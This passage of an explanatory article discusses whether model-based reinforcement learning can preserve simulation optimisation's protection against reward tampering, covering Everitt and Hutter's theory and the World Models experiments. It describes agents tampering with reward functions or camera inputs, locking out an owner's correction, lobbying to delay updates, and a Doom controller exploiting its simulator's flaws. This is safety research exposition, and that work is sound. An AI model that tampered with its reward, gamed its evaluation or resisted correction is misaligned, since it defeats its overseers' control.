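# Can model-based reinforcement learning match model-free methods and keep the safety of simulation optimisation?

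## Background: learning from reward, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical score, the reward. Such agents play Go, chess and many Atari video games better than people do. But a capable enough agent might find that interfering with whatever computes the reward earns more of it than doing the task. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) used the name simulation optimisation for a design that removes this incentive. The agent predicts the outcomes of its possible plans and scores them with its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing its future rewards. The design seems to need an agent with an explicit model of its environment. In 2018 practitioners often preferred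 agents without one because they needed less computation, so whether model-based agents can perform as well matters for safety.

### A robot at a sorting table

Take a robot arm at a table with two bins, one for cans and one for bottles. Objects arrive one at a time. At any moment the robot is in one of four states: can on the table, bottle on the table, can in the gripper, bottle in the gripper. It has three actions: close the gripper, open it over the can bin, open it over the bottle bin. The gripper slips one time in five and leaves the object where it was, and opening an empty gripper only wastes a step. An episode, meaning one complete attempt, ends when the object falls into a bin. The textbook name for such a set-up, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is a Markov decision process. (A real robot rarely has direct access to its state. It gets observations,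 such as camera images, and must work out the rest.)

The reward function is the rule that turns information about the world into a number the agent should maximise. Here it is a short program that reads a camera above the bins after every step and outputs +1 for an object in the right bin, −1 for an object in the wrong one and 0 otherwise. The received reward is the number that reaches the robot, whatever produced it. When everything works, the received reward equals the function's output, so the distinction is unnecessary in most textbooks.

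A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability for each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state.

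We can calculate the sorting robot's values by hand. When the object is already in the gripper, the best action earns 1 immediately, so that state's value is 1. When the object is still on the table, closing the gripper earns nothing immediately. It leads to the state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and back to the same state with probability 0.2, and the discount factor of 0.9 applies to both. If V is the value of the table state, then V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 0.88. The robot starts without the 0.8 probability or the scoring rule, so it has to learn to act well.

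### Learning the task without a model

A model-free agent learns values or actions directly from experience, without building an explicit model of how grippers and bins behave. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) names Q-learning (citing Watkins and Dayan, 1992) and policy gradient (citing Williams, 1992) as two basic algorithms.

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step the agent compares the old estimate with what just happened and moves part of the way towards it:

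Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the received reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and α the size of the correction; the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose α is 0.5 and the table starts at zero. The robot grips its first can and receives 0, so the table doesn't change. It then happens to open the gripper over the can bin and receives 1, and the entry for that action rises to 0.5. The entry for gripping changes only when the robot grips a second can. It rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because gripping now leads to a state with a positive estimate. Credit moves back one step per attempt, so a task with a hundred steps between the decisive action and the reward takes a great many attempts to learn. The robot must also keep trying actions that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong.

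Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using the table. The agent plays out an episode, then makes each action it took more likely if the return was high and less likely if it was low. Suppose the robot is holding a bottle and is at first equally likely to open the gripper over either bin. If a single adjustable number encodes that choice in a standard way and the correction size is 0.5, one successful drop raises the probability of the correct bin from 50 to about 56 per cent. In longer tasks, luck and unrelated actions also affect the return, so one good result is weak evidence and the agent has to average over many episodes.

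Both methods need little computation to choose an action. The Q-learner looks up three numbers and takes the largest. But both need a lot of real experience to learn. If each attempt takes the arm ten seconds, a hundred thousand attempts take eleven and a half days. The same problem appears when a neural network replaces the table, as in DQN, the Atari-playing program that made deep reinforcement learning famous. Leike and colleagues describe deep reinforcement learning as very sample-inefficient, and mention that learning a single Atari game takes weeks of real time.

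### Learning the task with a model

A model-based agent learns a model of its environment, or gets one from its designers, and uses it to choose or train its actions. The sorting robot could build its model by keeping counts. If 41 of its first 50 attempts to grip succeed, it estimates the chance of success at 82 per cent, close to the true 80. The model also records that an object released over a bin ends up in that bin. When the model has to predict camera images, a neural network replaces the counts, and researchers call the result a world model.

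The agent can use the model in two ways. It can plan by trying out courses of action in the model before each real move, then making the first move of the best one. Or it can generate rollouts (sequences of simulated steps) in the model and train a policy on them with Q-learning or policy gradient, as if they were real. In both cases, fifty real grips can support a million simulated ones. Needing fewer real attempts helps most when those attempts are slow or dangerous or wear out equipment.

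Using a model takes extra computation, either when the agent acts or when it trains. A planner that looks ten steps ahead with three actions available at each step faces 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible action sequences. At twenty steps the number is about 3.5 billion, and the planner has to search again at every move. Practical planners therefore search selectively or sample. An agent trained on rollouts does its extra computation during training, and then acts as quickly as any model-free agent. Either way, the agent also depends on its model being right. An error in the model becomes an error in the plan, a problem that an agent learning only from real experience does not have.

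The two kinds of learner also differ in how they adapt to a new scoring rule, which matters more for safety than for speed. Suppose the sorting robot's owner swaps the bins, so that cans now belong on the left and bottles on the right, and edits the scoring program to match. The robot's model of the gripper is still correct, so if it can run the new scoring program on its predictions, it can work out the new policy without touching a can. The Q-learner can't do this, because its entry of 0.88 for gripping a can combines the slipperiness of the gripper, the discount and the old scoring rule, and the old rule can't be separated out and replaced. It has to keep dropping objects into bins until its entries are correct again.

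Everitt and Hutter concede that the boundary between model-based and model-free learning is somewhat blurred in theory, since a model-free agent may build an implicit model while learning its values. They keep the distinction because some of their safety tools need access to an explicit model.

### Tampering, and rewards that were wrong from the start

In the sorting example, the score passes from the bins to the camera, then to the program, and then to the robot. The designer wants the robot to act on the bins, but a sufficiently capable robot could act on any later link in this chain instead.

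Reward function tampering is inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward function itself, its updates or its output. If the sorting robot can reach the computer that runs its scoring program, and changes the program so that every drop scores 100, its return per object rises about a hundredfold however badly it sorts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) shows the same problem in a small grid world. An agent moves diamonds and rocks, and earns +1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock. Two other squares hold these two reward values, and stepping on one flips the sign of the value it holds. The highest-scoring strategy is to step on the rock square and then fill the goal area with both rocks and diamonds. The definition specifies "inappropriate" influence because some changes to the reward function are legitimate.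 When the robot's owner edits the scoring program, that is correction, and a good design should permit it.

Reward-input tampering is inappropriate influence on the information that the reward function receives. The agent leaves the function's code unchanged but gives it false information. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a factory robot arranges coloured tape in a pattern that makes its reward function register the task as done. The sorting robot might cover its camera lens with a photograph of correctly filled bins.

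A misspecified reward function is a different failure, in which the designer wrote the wrong rule and the agent exploits it without altering anything. The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which Clark and Amodei (2016) trained an agent on the game's points. The agent found that it could score more by circling a small area and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while crashing into other boats, than by finishing the race. If the sorting robot's designer had given +1 for every object that crosses the rim of the right bin, and let the episode run on, the robot could have kept dipping one can in and out. Everitt and Hutter distinguish the two failures by whether the agent changed the process that computes reward or exploited a mistake in it. This distinction is clear for CoastRunners but less clear for a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt and points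 its camera at the clean half of the room. The robot has modified nothing, yet the reward function receives misleading input.

When the 2018 report appeared, misspecification had happened repeatedly in real systems, but the evidence for tampering was weaker. The report's real case of tampering comes from biology. Olds and Milner (1954) placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains, and according to the 2019 paper, the rats pressed the button that activated it until they forgot to eat and sleep. The cases involving artificial systems were hypothetical, and Everitt and Hutter present them as plausible for more advanced systems.

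The argument that a more capable agent would have an incentive to tamper rests on the learning rules rather than on those anecdotes. The r in the Q-learning formula is the received reward, and so is every term in the return that drives policy gradient. Once the sorting robot has stumbled on a way to make that number 100, the update treats it like any other reward and raises the estimate for whatever action produced it. Designers can lock away or encrypt the scoring program, but Everitt and Hutter do not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They therefore look for designs that give the agent no incentive to tamper with its reward.

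### Where the question comes from

Simulation optimisation is one of those designs. The idea is older than the name. Everitt and Hutter think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use it, in 2007, for agents that can rewrite their own code. In the 2019 paper, which supersedes the 2018 report, they rename it current-RF optimisation (RF for reward function) and cite Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), as the source of the earlier term.

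Everitt and Hutter take only a few lines to tie the design to model-based agents. A simulation optimiser must first predict a future, then evaluate the prediction with a reward function. An agent with an explicit model can keep the two steps separate. Everitt and Hutter write that model-free agents "seem to offer no way of disentangling the simulation from the evaluation", which is the difficulty the Q-learner had with the swapped bins. They hedge the claim with "likely" and "seem", offer no proof, and call a model-free version "an interesting open question".

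The claim was awkward in 2018 because, as the same report observes elsewhere, model-free agents such as DQN were often preferred in practice. They maximise a value function step by step and so avoid planning, which takes a lot of computation. The report cites a single recent result as a promising sign for the model-based approach, the World Models experiments in which David Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a video game inside a simulator that it had learned. The report puts quotation marks around "practical" when describing such applications, and it ends its discussion of safety tools with a list of open problems, the first of which is how to construct practical algorithms for simulation optimisation.

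That question is hard to answer because the theory is about ideal agents, which update their beliefs perfectly and find the best policy for those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter themselves warn against reading too much into such results for agents built from neural networks. Their later pseudo-code for a simulation optimiser loops over every possible policy. The sorting robot has four states and three actions, so only 81 policies always take the same action in the same state, and a computer can quickly check them all. If camera images replaced the four states, no computer could finish the loop. Another method would have to replace it, and that method may not keep the property that made the design attractive. For instance, many model-based agents learn to predict received reward along with everything else, then plan to maximise the predicted reward. Everitt and Hutter point out that after a few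 accidental encounters with tampered rewards, such an agent may come to predict high reward from tampering and pursue it. They list Ha and Schmidhuber's work among the examples of such agents.

The question is partly whether model-based agents can match the performance of model-free ones at a cost people will pay. It is also whether the methods that achieve this performance still produce an agent that judges its predicted futures by its current reward function, rather than one that has only learned to predict the reward it will receive.

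## How simulation optimisation removes the motive to tamper with reward

### Two objectives

An agent that maximises received reward and a simulation optimiser can use the same model to predict the same futures. They differ in what they add up. Everitt and Hutter set the two objectives side by side in the 2018 report. In slightly simplified notation they look like this:

Received reward: Σₖ γᵏ rₖ

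Simulation optimisation at time t: Σₖ γᵏ Rₜ(hₖ)

As before, γ is the discount factor and rₖ the reward received at step k. Rₜ is the reward function as it stands at time t, when the agent chooses its action, and hₖ is the history of actions and observations up to step k. The agent has to simulate whatever part of that history lies in the future. (Both sums also include past steps, but these add the same amount to every plan.)

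Suppose the sorting robot is at step 3 and is considering step 7. The received-reward objective contains r₇, the number that will reach the robot at step 7. That number depends on every link between the bins and the robot, including the step-7 scoring program, and the robot has several chances to change these links before then. The simulation objective instead contains R₃(h₇), the score that the step-3 program gives to a simulated history up to step 7. This term doesn't include r₇ or the later programs, R₄ to R₇, so changing them adds nothing to the sum. R₃ is in the term, but it was in place before the robot chose its action, so the action can't change it. The robot can raise the score only through the bins and the camera's view.

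Everitt and Hutter distinguish the usual agent, which simulates the rewards it will receive, from a simulation optimiser, which simulates futures and evaluates them with its present reward function. They prove that if every received reward in a history is at its maximum, that history is optimal for the usual agent, however the rewards came about. The same history is optimal for a simulation optimiser only if its present reward function also rates it as optimal.

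The design requires the agent to be able to run its reward function on imagined inputs, whereas in the standard set-up it only receives numbers from that function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this ability query access in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The protection applies only to the current choice. At step 4 the robot plans again with R₄, and if something has altered the reward function in the meantime, the robot plans with the altered version from then on.

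Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the replacement yields more utility than keeping the current code. It may even replace its utility function, which defines what it is trying to achieve, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Bill Hibbard proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value, as measured by its current utility function, will not choose to modify that function.

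Protecting the utility function does not by itself protect the reward function. Schmidhuber's example of a utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs, which still depends on received reward. A machine with this utility function would keep its aim of collecting high inputs, regardless of what produced them. Schmidhuber mentions that if a task amounts to activating a pleasure centre as fast as possible for ever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. So the objective has to apply the present reward function to predicted futures, rather than just add up the reward inputs.

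### Ten steps with the sorting robot

Suppose the sorting robot has ten steps left and does not discount future reward. Sorting earns a reward of 1 per step. Tampering takes two steps, during which the robot sorts nothing. After that, the scoring program outputs a reward of 5 at every step, whatever the robot does.

The received-reward agent expects eight steps at 5, which makes 40, against 10 for honest work. It tampers.

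A simulation optimiser ignores the rewards of 5 it would receive after tampering, because the present program would not award them. The value it gives to the last eight steps depends on how it assumes it will act in them. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. It therefore expects to score 8 by tampering for two steps and then sorting for eight, and 10 by sorting throughout, so it sorts. A TI-considering agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions. After tampering it would receive 5 for any action, so it expects that it would stop sorting. It values tampering at 0 and sorting at 10, so it also sorts.

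Time-inconsistency (TI) means that an agent abandons its earlier plans because its objective has changed. For example, an agent might spend an hour carrying rocks to a goal area and the next hour carrying them out again because someone edited its reward function in between.

Neither agent tampers here, but the margins differ. The TI-ignoring agent avoids tampering only because it wastes two steps. If tampering took no time, this agent would compare 10 with 10 and have no preference, while the TI-considering agent would still compare 0 with 10. The TI-considering agent's choice depends on how the change would affect its behaviour. If the altered program gave a reward of 5 for each correct drop and nothing otherwise, the altered robot would keep sorting. Tampering would then lose only the two steps it takes, and the TI-considering agent would also compare 8 with 10.

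The distinction has had several names. Everitt, Filan and colleagues, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), called an agent hedonistic if it judges the future by its future utility function, and either ignorant or realistic if it judges by its present one. The word "ignorant" can mislead because, as they point out, an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still optimise the ignorant objective. A TI-ignoring agent may be able to predict that its program will change, but it leaves this out when it works out its own future actions.

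### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Everitt and Hutter generalise the argument using causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for a quantity it maximises, and a circle for anything else that matters. Solid arrows show causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the agent has when it makes that decision.

An event is an instrumental goal for the agent if the agent can cause it and it raises the agent's reward. Influencing something can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The received-reward agent has two kinds of path. The intended kind, through the bins, runs from the first action to the next state of the world and then to the reward. The other kind is tampering, which runs from the first action to the next reward function and then to the reward.

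In the diagram for simulation optimisation, every reward depends on a state and on the present reward function. No arrow leads from the agent's action to the present reward function, so there is no direct path for tampering. The TI-considering agent still has an indirect path, from the first action to the next reward function, then to the second action, the third state and its reward. The agent may use this path to keep its later actions in line with its present aims, by preserving the reward function. The diagram for the TI-ignoring agent lacks this path too, because the agent plans its second action as if the present reward function governed that action.

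If the diagram is right, a missing path proves that there is no incentive. When the path is present, an incentive is possible but not certain, because an arrow may carry no influence in a particular case. The method also assumes a competent agent. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that such diagrams do not highlight problems caused by bounded rationality or by inputs designed to fool an imperfect system.

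The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld illustrates these paths. In the version that Everitt and Hutter use in the 2021 revision of their paper, the reward function initially rewards rocks in the goal area, although the user wants diamonds. When the agent walks over the square the user occupies, both reward values are reset to what the user intended. That square is directly below the agent's starting point, which has a wall on its right, so the shortest way to the rocks and diamonds leads over it. The squares that hold the reward values are off to the left. Everitt and Hutter count it as tampering if the agent steps on those squares or walks round the user.

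- The received-reward agent tampers here too, setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.
- The TI-considering agent walks round the user, keeps off the value squares and gathers rocks. By its present function, a corrected self that gathered diamonds would be a loss. It has changed nothing in the reward function, but it has evaded the correction and does the wrong task.
- The TI-ignoring agent walks over the user, since the correction makes no difference to the value of its plan and a detour would delay the first reward. Once corrected, it gathers diamonds.

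The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of the map's layout. It has no motive to seek the user out, so it would keep gathering rocks if the user stood in a far corner. All three results come from working out what an optimal agent would do. In a related gridworld, Everitt and colleagues also trained agents and found the same contrast between maximising received reward and using the current reward function.

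### Protection from correction and from accidents

The ten-step example also shows the drawback of each type. Suppose the owner plans to come in after step 3 and edit the scoring program so that the robot sorts glass by colour from then on, which the present program doesn't reward. The robot can use one step to lock the door. A TI-considering robot calculates that it will score 9 if it locks the door and 3 if it doesn't, so it locks it. A TI-ignoring robot calculates 9 if it locks the door and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the door alone.

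Now suppose a hacker is at the door instead. The numbers are the same, so the TI-considering robot keeps the hacker out and the TI-ignoring robot doesn't try to. Neither robot distinguishes a correction from an attack, because the calculation includes only the present reward function and what the robot will do later. Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will generally try to preserve their utility functions, but his argument describes only TI-considering agents.

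In the 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter explain why accidents that corrupt the reward function are worse than most others. A robot that damages its own motors usually leaves the world much as it would have been without the robot, but one with a corrupted objective keeps working competently, quite possibly against its original objective. A TI-considering agent that improves its own software will take care not to corrupt its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to improve itself, because it does not count the benefit to its later policies. The TI-ignoring agent is open to correction, but if it builds helpers to pursue its present goals, correcting the main agent may leave the helpers' reward functions unchanged.

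Designers who are unsure which type they need have reason to start with a TI-ignoring agent, because it will not resist being turned into a TI-considering one, while a TI-considering agent will resist the opposite change. The TI-ignoring agent is also simpler to compute. In Everitt and Hutter's pseudo-code, it scores each policy with the current reward function and picks the best. The TI-considering agent must also predict future reward functions. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best action at each step for every possible state and reward function.

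*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes another way to produce TI-ignoring behaviour. The agent has a fixed outer reward function that applies whichever inner function people last uploaded. When they upload a new one, the outer function adds an amount equal to the value the agent could expect under the old function minus the value it can expect under the new one, so the agent neither gains nor loses from the update. Holtman proves that, as long as the upload terminal works properly, the agent always acts as it would if the current inner function were permanent.

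Holtman's test case is a simulated car factory. The agent's first function gives 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After the agent's sixth action, people switch to a function that gives −2 for each petrol car, unless the agent lobbies them to wait. The switch lowers the best score per step from 20 to 10. A step spent lobbying produces nine petrol cars instead of ten, which lowers the score by 2. If one lobbying step delays the switch by one step, lobbying raises the total score, and an agent without the compensation lobbies. The agent with the compensation never does, however effective Holtman makes the lobbying. But it also will not interfere if people later make the mistake of switching back to petrol cars.

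### Three assumptions

The claims about both types depend on assumptions that Everitt and Hutter think are easy to miss without the diagrams. They have now switched from histories to states of the world, so a reward is the current reward function applied to a predicted state.

The claim that simulation optimisation removes the motive to tamper with reward rests partly on the assumption that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if other parties can read the function and respond to it. For example, an agent negotiating with another program might rewrite its own reward function to prove that it will cooperate. It would do so to influence the other program's response, and its original function could well rate the result highly.

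The reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Suppose the sorting robot's owner knows what tomorrow's delivery will contain and would repair a damaged scoring program with that delivery in mind. A TI-considering robot might then damage the program to learn from the repair what is coming. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it plans as though its later selves will not see the later reward functions, because it then expects the information to be useless.

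Finally, the reward function must be state-based. The reward it assigns to a future moment may depend on the state of the world at that moment, but not on what the reward function has become by then. If a designer wants the robot to keep its software up to date and adds a bonus for every new version of the reward function, the current function rewards its own replacement. Judging plans by the current function then no longer removes the motive to tamper.

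Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have concerning its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function at all, and this stronger claim requires only that the function be private and state-based. Everitt and Hutter concede that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and recommend judging case by case. Privacy looks the hardest to guarantee for a deployed system, since engineers will want to inspect its reward function and will act on what they find.

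### Uninfluenceable learning

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but does not plan for them. In an example from the 2018 report, an agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but the reward function it is learning from them does not yet reflect this. If the agent judges plans by the current function, it is likely to steal until someone notices and corrects it.

The main theoretical alternative lets the agent anticipate corrections without giving it a motive to steer them. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2020) call a reward-learning process uninfluenceable if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to build one. In direct learning, the agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about the reward function the user intends, and tries to maximise that function. In the gridworld, such an agent goes to the user as soon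 as possible if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. In the counterfactual method, the agent estimates which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function.

Both methods can take a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a motive to gather information, which might lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. Direct learning also needs a rule relating the user's instructions to the user's intentions. The designer has to write this rule because the agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn the rule from data. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it in the imagined case. Everitt and Hutter therefore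 suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns uninfluenceably but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that returns the current reward function, which leaves an ordinary TI-ignoring simulation optimiser.

### What the argument leaves open

Simulation optimisation does not fix a reward function that was wrong from the start. An agent that used the CoastRunners points as its reward function would plan to drive in the same circles as Clark and Amodei's agent, because the current reward function scores those circles highly. Query access might make such loopholes easier to find, since the agent can evaluate the function on any number of imagined histories.

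Reward-input tampering also remains possible, because the robot can influence the observations in the history hₖ. If it predicts that a photograph over the lens will produce images of correctly filled bins, the current scoring program will give that plan the maximum score. The history also records the robot's actions, so a reward function that reads all of it could in principle detect the tampering. Everitt and Hutter show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards the agent only while it follows that policy, and a designer who could write it could more easily program the policy directly. They also discuss applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to its raw observations.

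The argument covers tampering as a means to reward, but not tampering as a side effect. Holtman notes that an agent might take apart its stop button or upload terminal because the parts are useful. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to change its reward function, but it also has no reason to avoid dismantling the computer that stores it.

Another limit is that the theory assumes fixed channels for the agent's actions and observations. The agent considers only policies that turn observations from these channels into actions through them, so its options don't include acting through some other channel to fake the original observations. This holds by definition for the ideal agents of the 2018 report. Everitt and Hutter say that it may not hold for practical approximations, and that how to ensure it does is an important open question.

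The analysis also concerns the designer's stated objective. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish outer alignment, whether the training objective is a good one, from inner alignment, whether the trained system ends up pursuing it. Everitt and Hutter classify their work as entirely about outer alignment. A network trained to maximise the simulation objective could acquire some other goal that happened to earn good scores during training, such as keeping the score display high. The diagram would then describe the training objective, not the network's goal, so a missing path would not be evidence that the network lacks a motive to tamper.

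## Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models: training an agent inside a learned simulator

A simulation optimiser needs a model accurate enough to judge plans by. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained models of two video games on recordings of random play. In a car-racing game, the model gave the agent useful information, but the agent learned to drive in the real game. In a game based on the shooter Doom, the agent trained entirely inside the model and then played the real game. The Doom experiment is much closer to simulation optimisation, and it showed how an agent can exploit errors in its own model.

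In 1990 Schmidhuber had already described a controller coupled to a recurrent neural network that predicted its world, and other researchers had tried simpler networks in the 1980s. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) traces the field to two origins in 1990, Schmidhuber's differentiable world models and Dyna, a scheme in which an agent learns from both real and simulated steps, and places *World Models* under "The Deep Revival". Replacing the real environment completely was still unusual in 2018. Ha and Schmidhuber note in the conference version of their paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), that most model-based methods learned a model but still trained in the real environment.

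### The three parts

For each game, an agent first played 10,000 rollouts using random actions while the program recorded those actions and the images on the screen. These recordings were the training data for two neural networks.

The first network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each frame. A frame has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. An encoder reduces these to a latent state z, which has 32 numbers in car racing and 64 in Doom, and a decoder reconstructs an approximation of the frame from z. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in z, then draws the number at random from the bell curve they define. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed frames. It also penalises latent states that stray far from a standard bell curve, which makes the system more robust when it later works with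 latent states that don't come from real frames. The network has 4,348,547 parameters in the car-racing version.

A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving or where a fireball is heading. A recurrent network supplies this information through a hidden state h, a vector that it updates at every step from the latest latent state and action. It learns to predict the next latent state:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

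Here aₜ is the action at step t. The prediction is a probability distribution, built as a weighted mixture of five bell curves. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing, because different curves can represent different outcomes, while a single curve would have to cover both with one average. The car-racing version of this network has 422,368 parameters.

The controller chooses the actions, and it is tiny. It multiplies the latent state and the hidden state by a table of weights and adds a constant:

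aₜ = W [zₜ hₜ] + b

In car racing, the controller takes 288 inputs, the 32 numbers in z and the 256 in h, and has three outputs, for steering, acceleration and braking. It therefore has 3 × 288 weights and 3 constants, or 867 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately kept it small because it learns from reward, and it is hard to tell from a reward which of many earlier actions earned it. The two large predictive networks can learn from their prediction errors at every step, so they hold most of the complexity and leave the controller only a small search.

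An evolution strategy called CMA-ES searches for the controller's weights. In each generation it draws 64 settings of the weights, plays 16 rollouts with each and averages the scores. It then shifts the distribution it draws from towards the higher-scoring settings before drawing the next generation. It needs only the total score of each rollout, not the reward earned by each action.

### Car racing: a controller trained on real reward

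The car-racing game generates a new track for every rollout. The agent loses 0.1 points per frame and earns 1,000 points in total for visiting every tile, so a car that covers the whole track in 800 frames scores 920. (*Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (Risi and Stanley, 2019) gives the total as 100, which must be a slip, since its own agent scores 903.) The task counts as solved when an agent averages at least 900 over 100 consecutive tracks. In his notes on reproducing the work, *world models experiments* (2018), Ha says he can usually score above 800 himself by driving carefully but finds it hard to exceed 900 consistently.

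The full agent scored 906 ± 21 (mean and standard deviation over 100 tracks). Without the recurrent part, the controller saw only the current latent state and scored 632 ± 251, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a layer of 40 units to this controller raised the score to 788 ± 141. Earlier model-free attempts with A3C, a policy gradient method, had scored 591 and 652, and the best score on the public leaderboard was 838. Ha and Schmidhuber believed their agent was the first to solve the task.

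This controller was trained in the real game, not inside the model. The autoencoder and the recurrent network received no information about reward, and the evolution strategy scored each controller by the rewards it collected in the game. Reaching an average score of 900 took 1,800 generations. With 64 controllers per generation and 16 rollouts per controller, that is about 1.8 million real rollouts, compared with 10,000 to train the model. The model therefore saved little or no real experience. The controller reads the recurrent network's hidden state as an extra input and acts immediately, without using the model to generate possible futures.

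It is also doubtful that the recurrent network's predictions caused the improvement. Tallec and colleagues reproduced the experiment in a blog post titled *world models* and scored 860 ± 120. They then left the recurrent network untrained, at its random initial weights, and scored 870 ± 120. They argue that even a random recurrent network carries traces of earlier frames in its hidden state, including the car's speed, and that this is enough for the task. The comparison between 906 and 632 therefore shows the value of memory, but perhaps not of prediction.

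Risi and Stanley kept the same architecture but evolved all three parts together with a genetic algorithm that selected only for driving. They reached a similar score, 903 ± 72, without ever training the recurrent network to predict frames or the autoencoder to rebuild them. When they left both networks random and evolved only the controller, it did not learn to drive. Learning to drive evidently requires some useful processing of the images, but not an accurate simulator.

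In the previous section's terms, the car-racing agent maximises received reward. If some sequence of steering commands had corrupted the game's score counter and raised the score, the evolution strategy would have favoured controllers that produced that sequence.

### Doom: training only inside the model

The other experiment used VizDoom, a research platform built on Doom. In the scenario Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay still. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute of play. The task counts as solved when the agent averages more than 750 time steps over 100 consecutive rollouts.

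To make the recurrent network stand in for the game, Ha and Schmidhuber only had to make it also predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. A simulated rollout begins with a latent state from the start of an episode. The controller picks an action, and the recurrent network outputs a probability of death and a distribution for the next latent state. The program draws a latent state from the distribution and passes it back to the controller. If the probability of death exceeds 50 per cent, the rollout ends. Otherwise the survival count goes up by one and the cycle repeats. The simulation needs no images, so it runs faster than the real game.

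The learned game was recognisably Doom. When the agent chose to go left, the simulated view moved left, and walls stopped the agent at both sides of the room. Several fireballs could be in flight at once, each keeping its own direction. But the imitation had visible flaws, such as that the number of monsters could be wrong.

The best controller survived an average of 1,092 steps in the real game, well above the threshold and the leaderboard's 820. It never played the real game during training, and the only real experience used was the 10,000 random rollouts. A random player survives about 210 steps, so these rollouts total roughly two million steps, or about 17 hours of play. Ha writes in *world models experiments* that the whole experiment takes less than a day to reproduce on rented machines, while getting the car's score above 900 might take weeks.

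### How the controller cheated

In early runs, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it fade. The monsters in the actual game don't respond like this. The controller's high simulated score depended on a flaw in the recurrent network.

This is model exploitation, meaning plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. It happens because the model learned from random play, which makes it fairly accurate in situations that a random player gets into but leaves its errors elsewhere uncorrected. A controller strongly optimised for survival will try movements that a random player almost never makes, and some of these lead to states where the predictions are badly wrong. If an error happens to favour survival, the evolution strategy selects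 controllers that exploit it.

The controller's inputs made the flaw easier to find. The Doom controller received the latent state and the recurrent network's entire internal memory, 1,088 numbers in all. In the simulated game, the network computes the next frame from that memory, so the memory is part of the game, whereas in the real game it only summarises what the agent has seen. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to all the internal states and memory of the game engine. The controller can't write to the memory directly, but each action changes it, and the controller can read the result before choosing the next action. It can therefore learn to steer the memory towards values at which no fireball appears.

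Policies had exploited simulator errors before. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a case from 2017. But the Doom controller appears to be the first clear demonstration of this in an agent that learns a neural simulator from images and then trains inside it. The experiment is unusually useful because it includes a way to vary the problem and measure the effect.

### Turning up the temperature

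A parameter called temperature, τ, controls how random the simulated game is. Ha had used it earlier in a network that drew sketches. Before drawing the next latent state, the program divides the logarithm of each curve's weight in the mixture by τ, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and multiplies each curve's variance by τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the network's prediction unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcome, and higher ones make unlikely outcomes more common.

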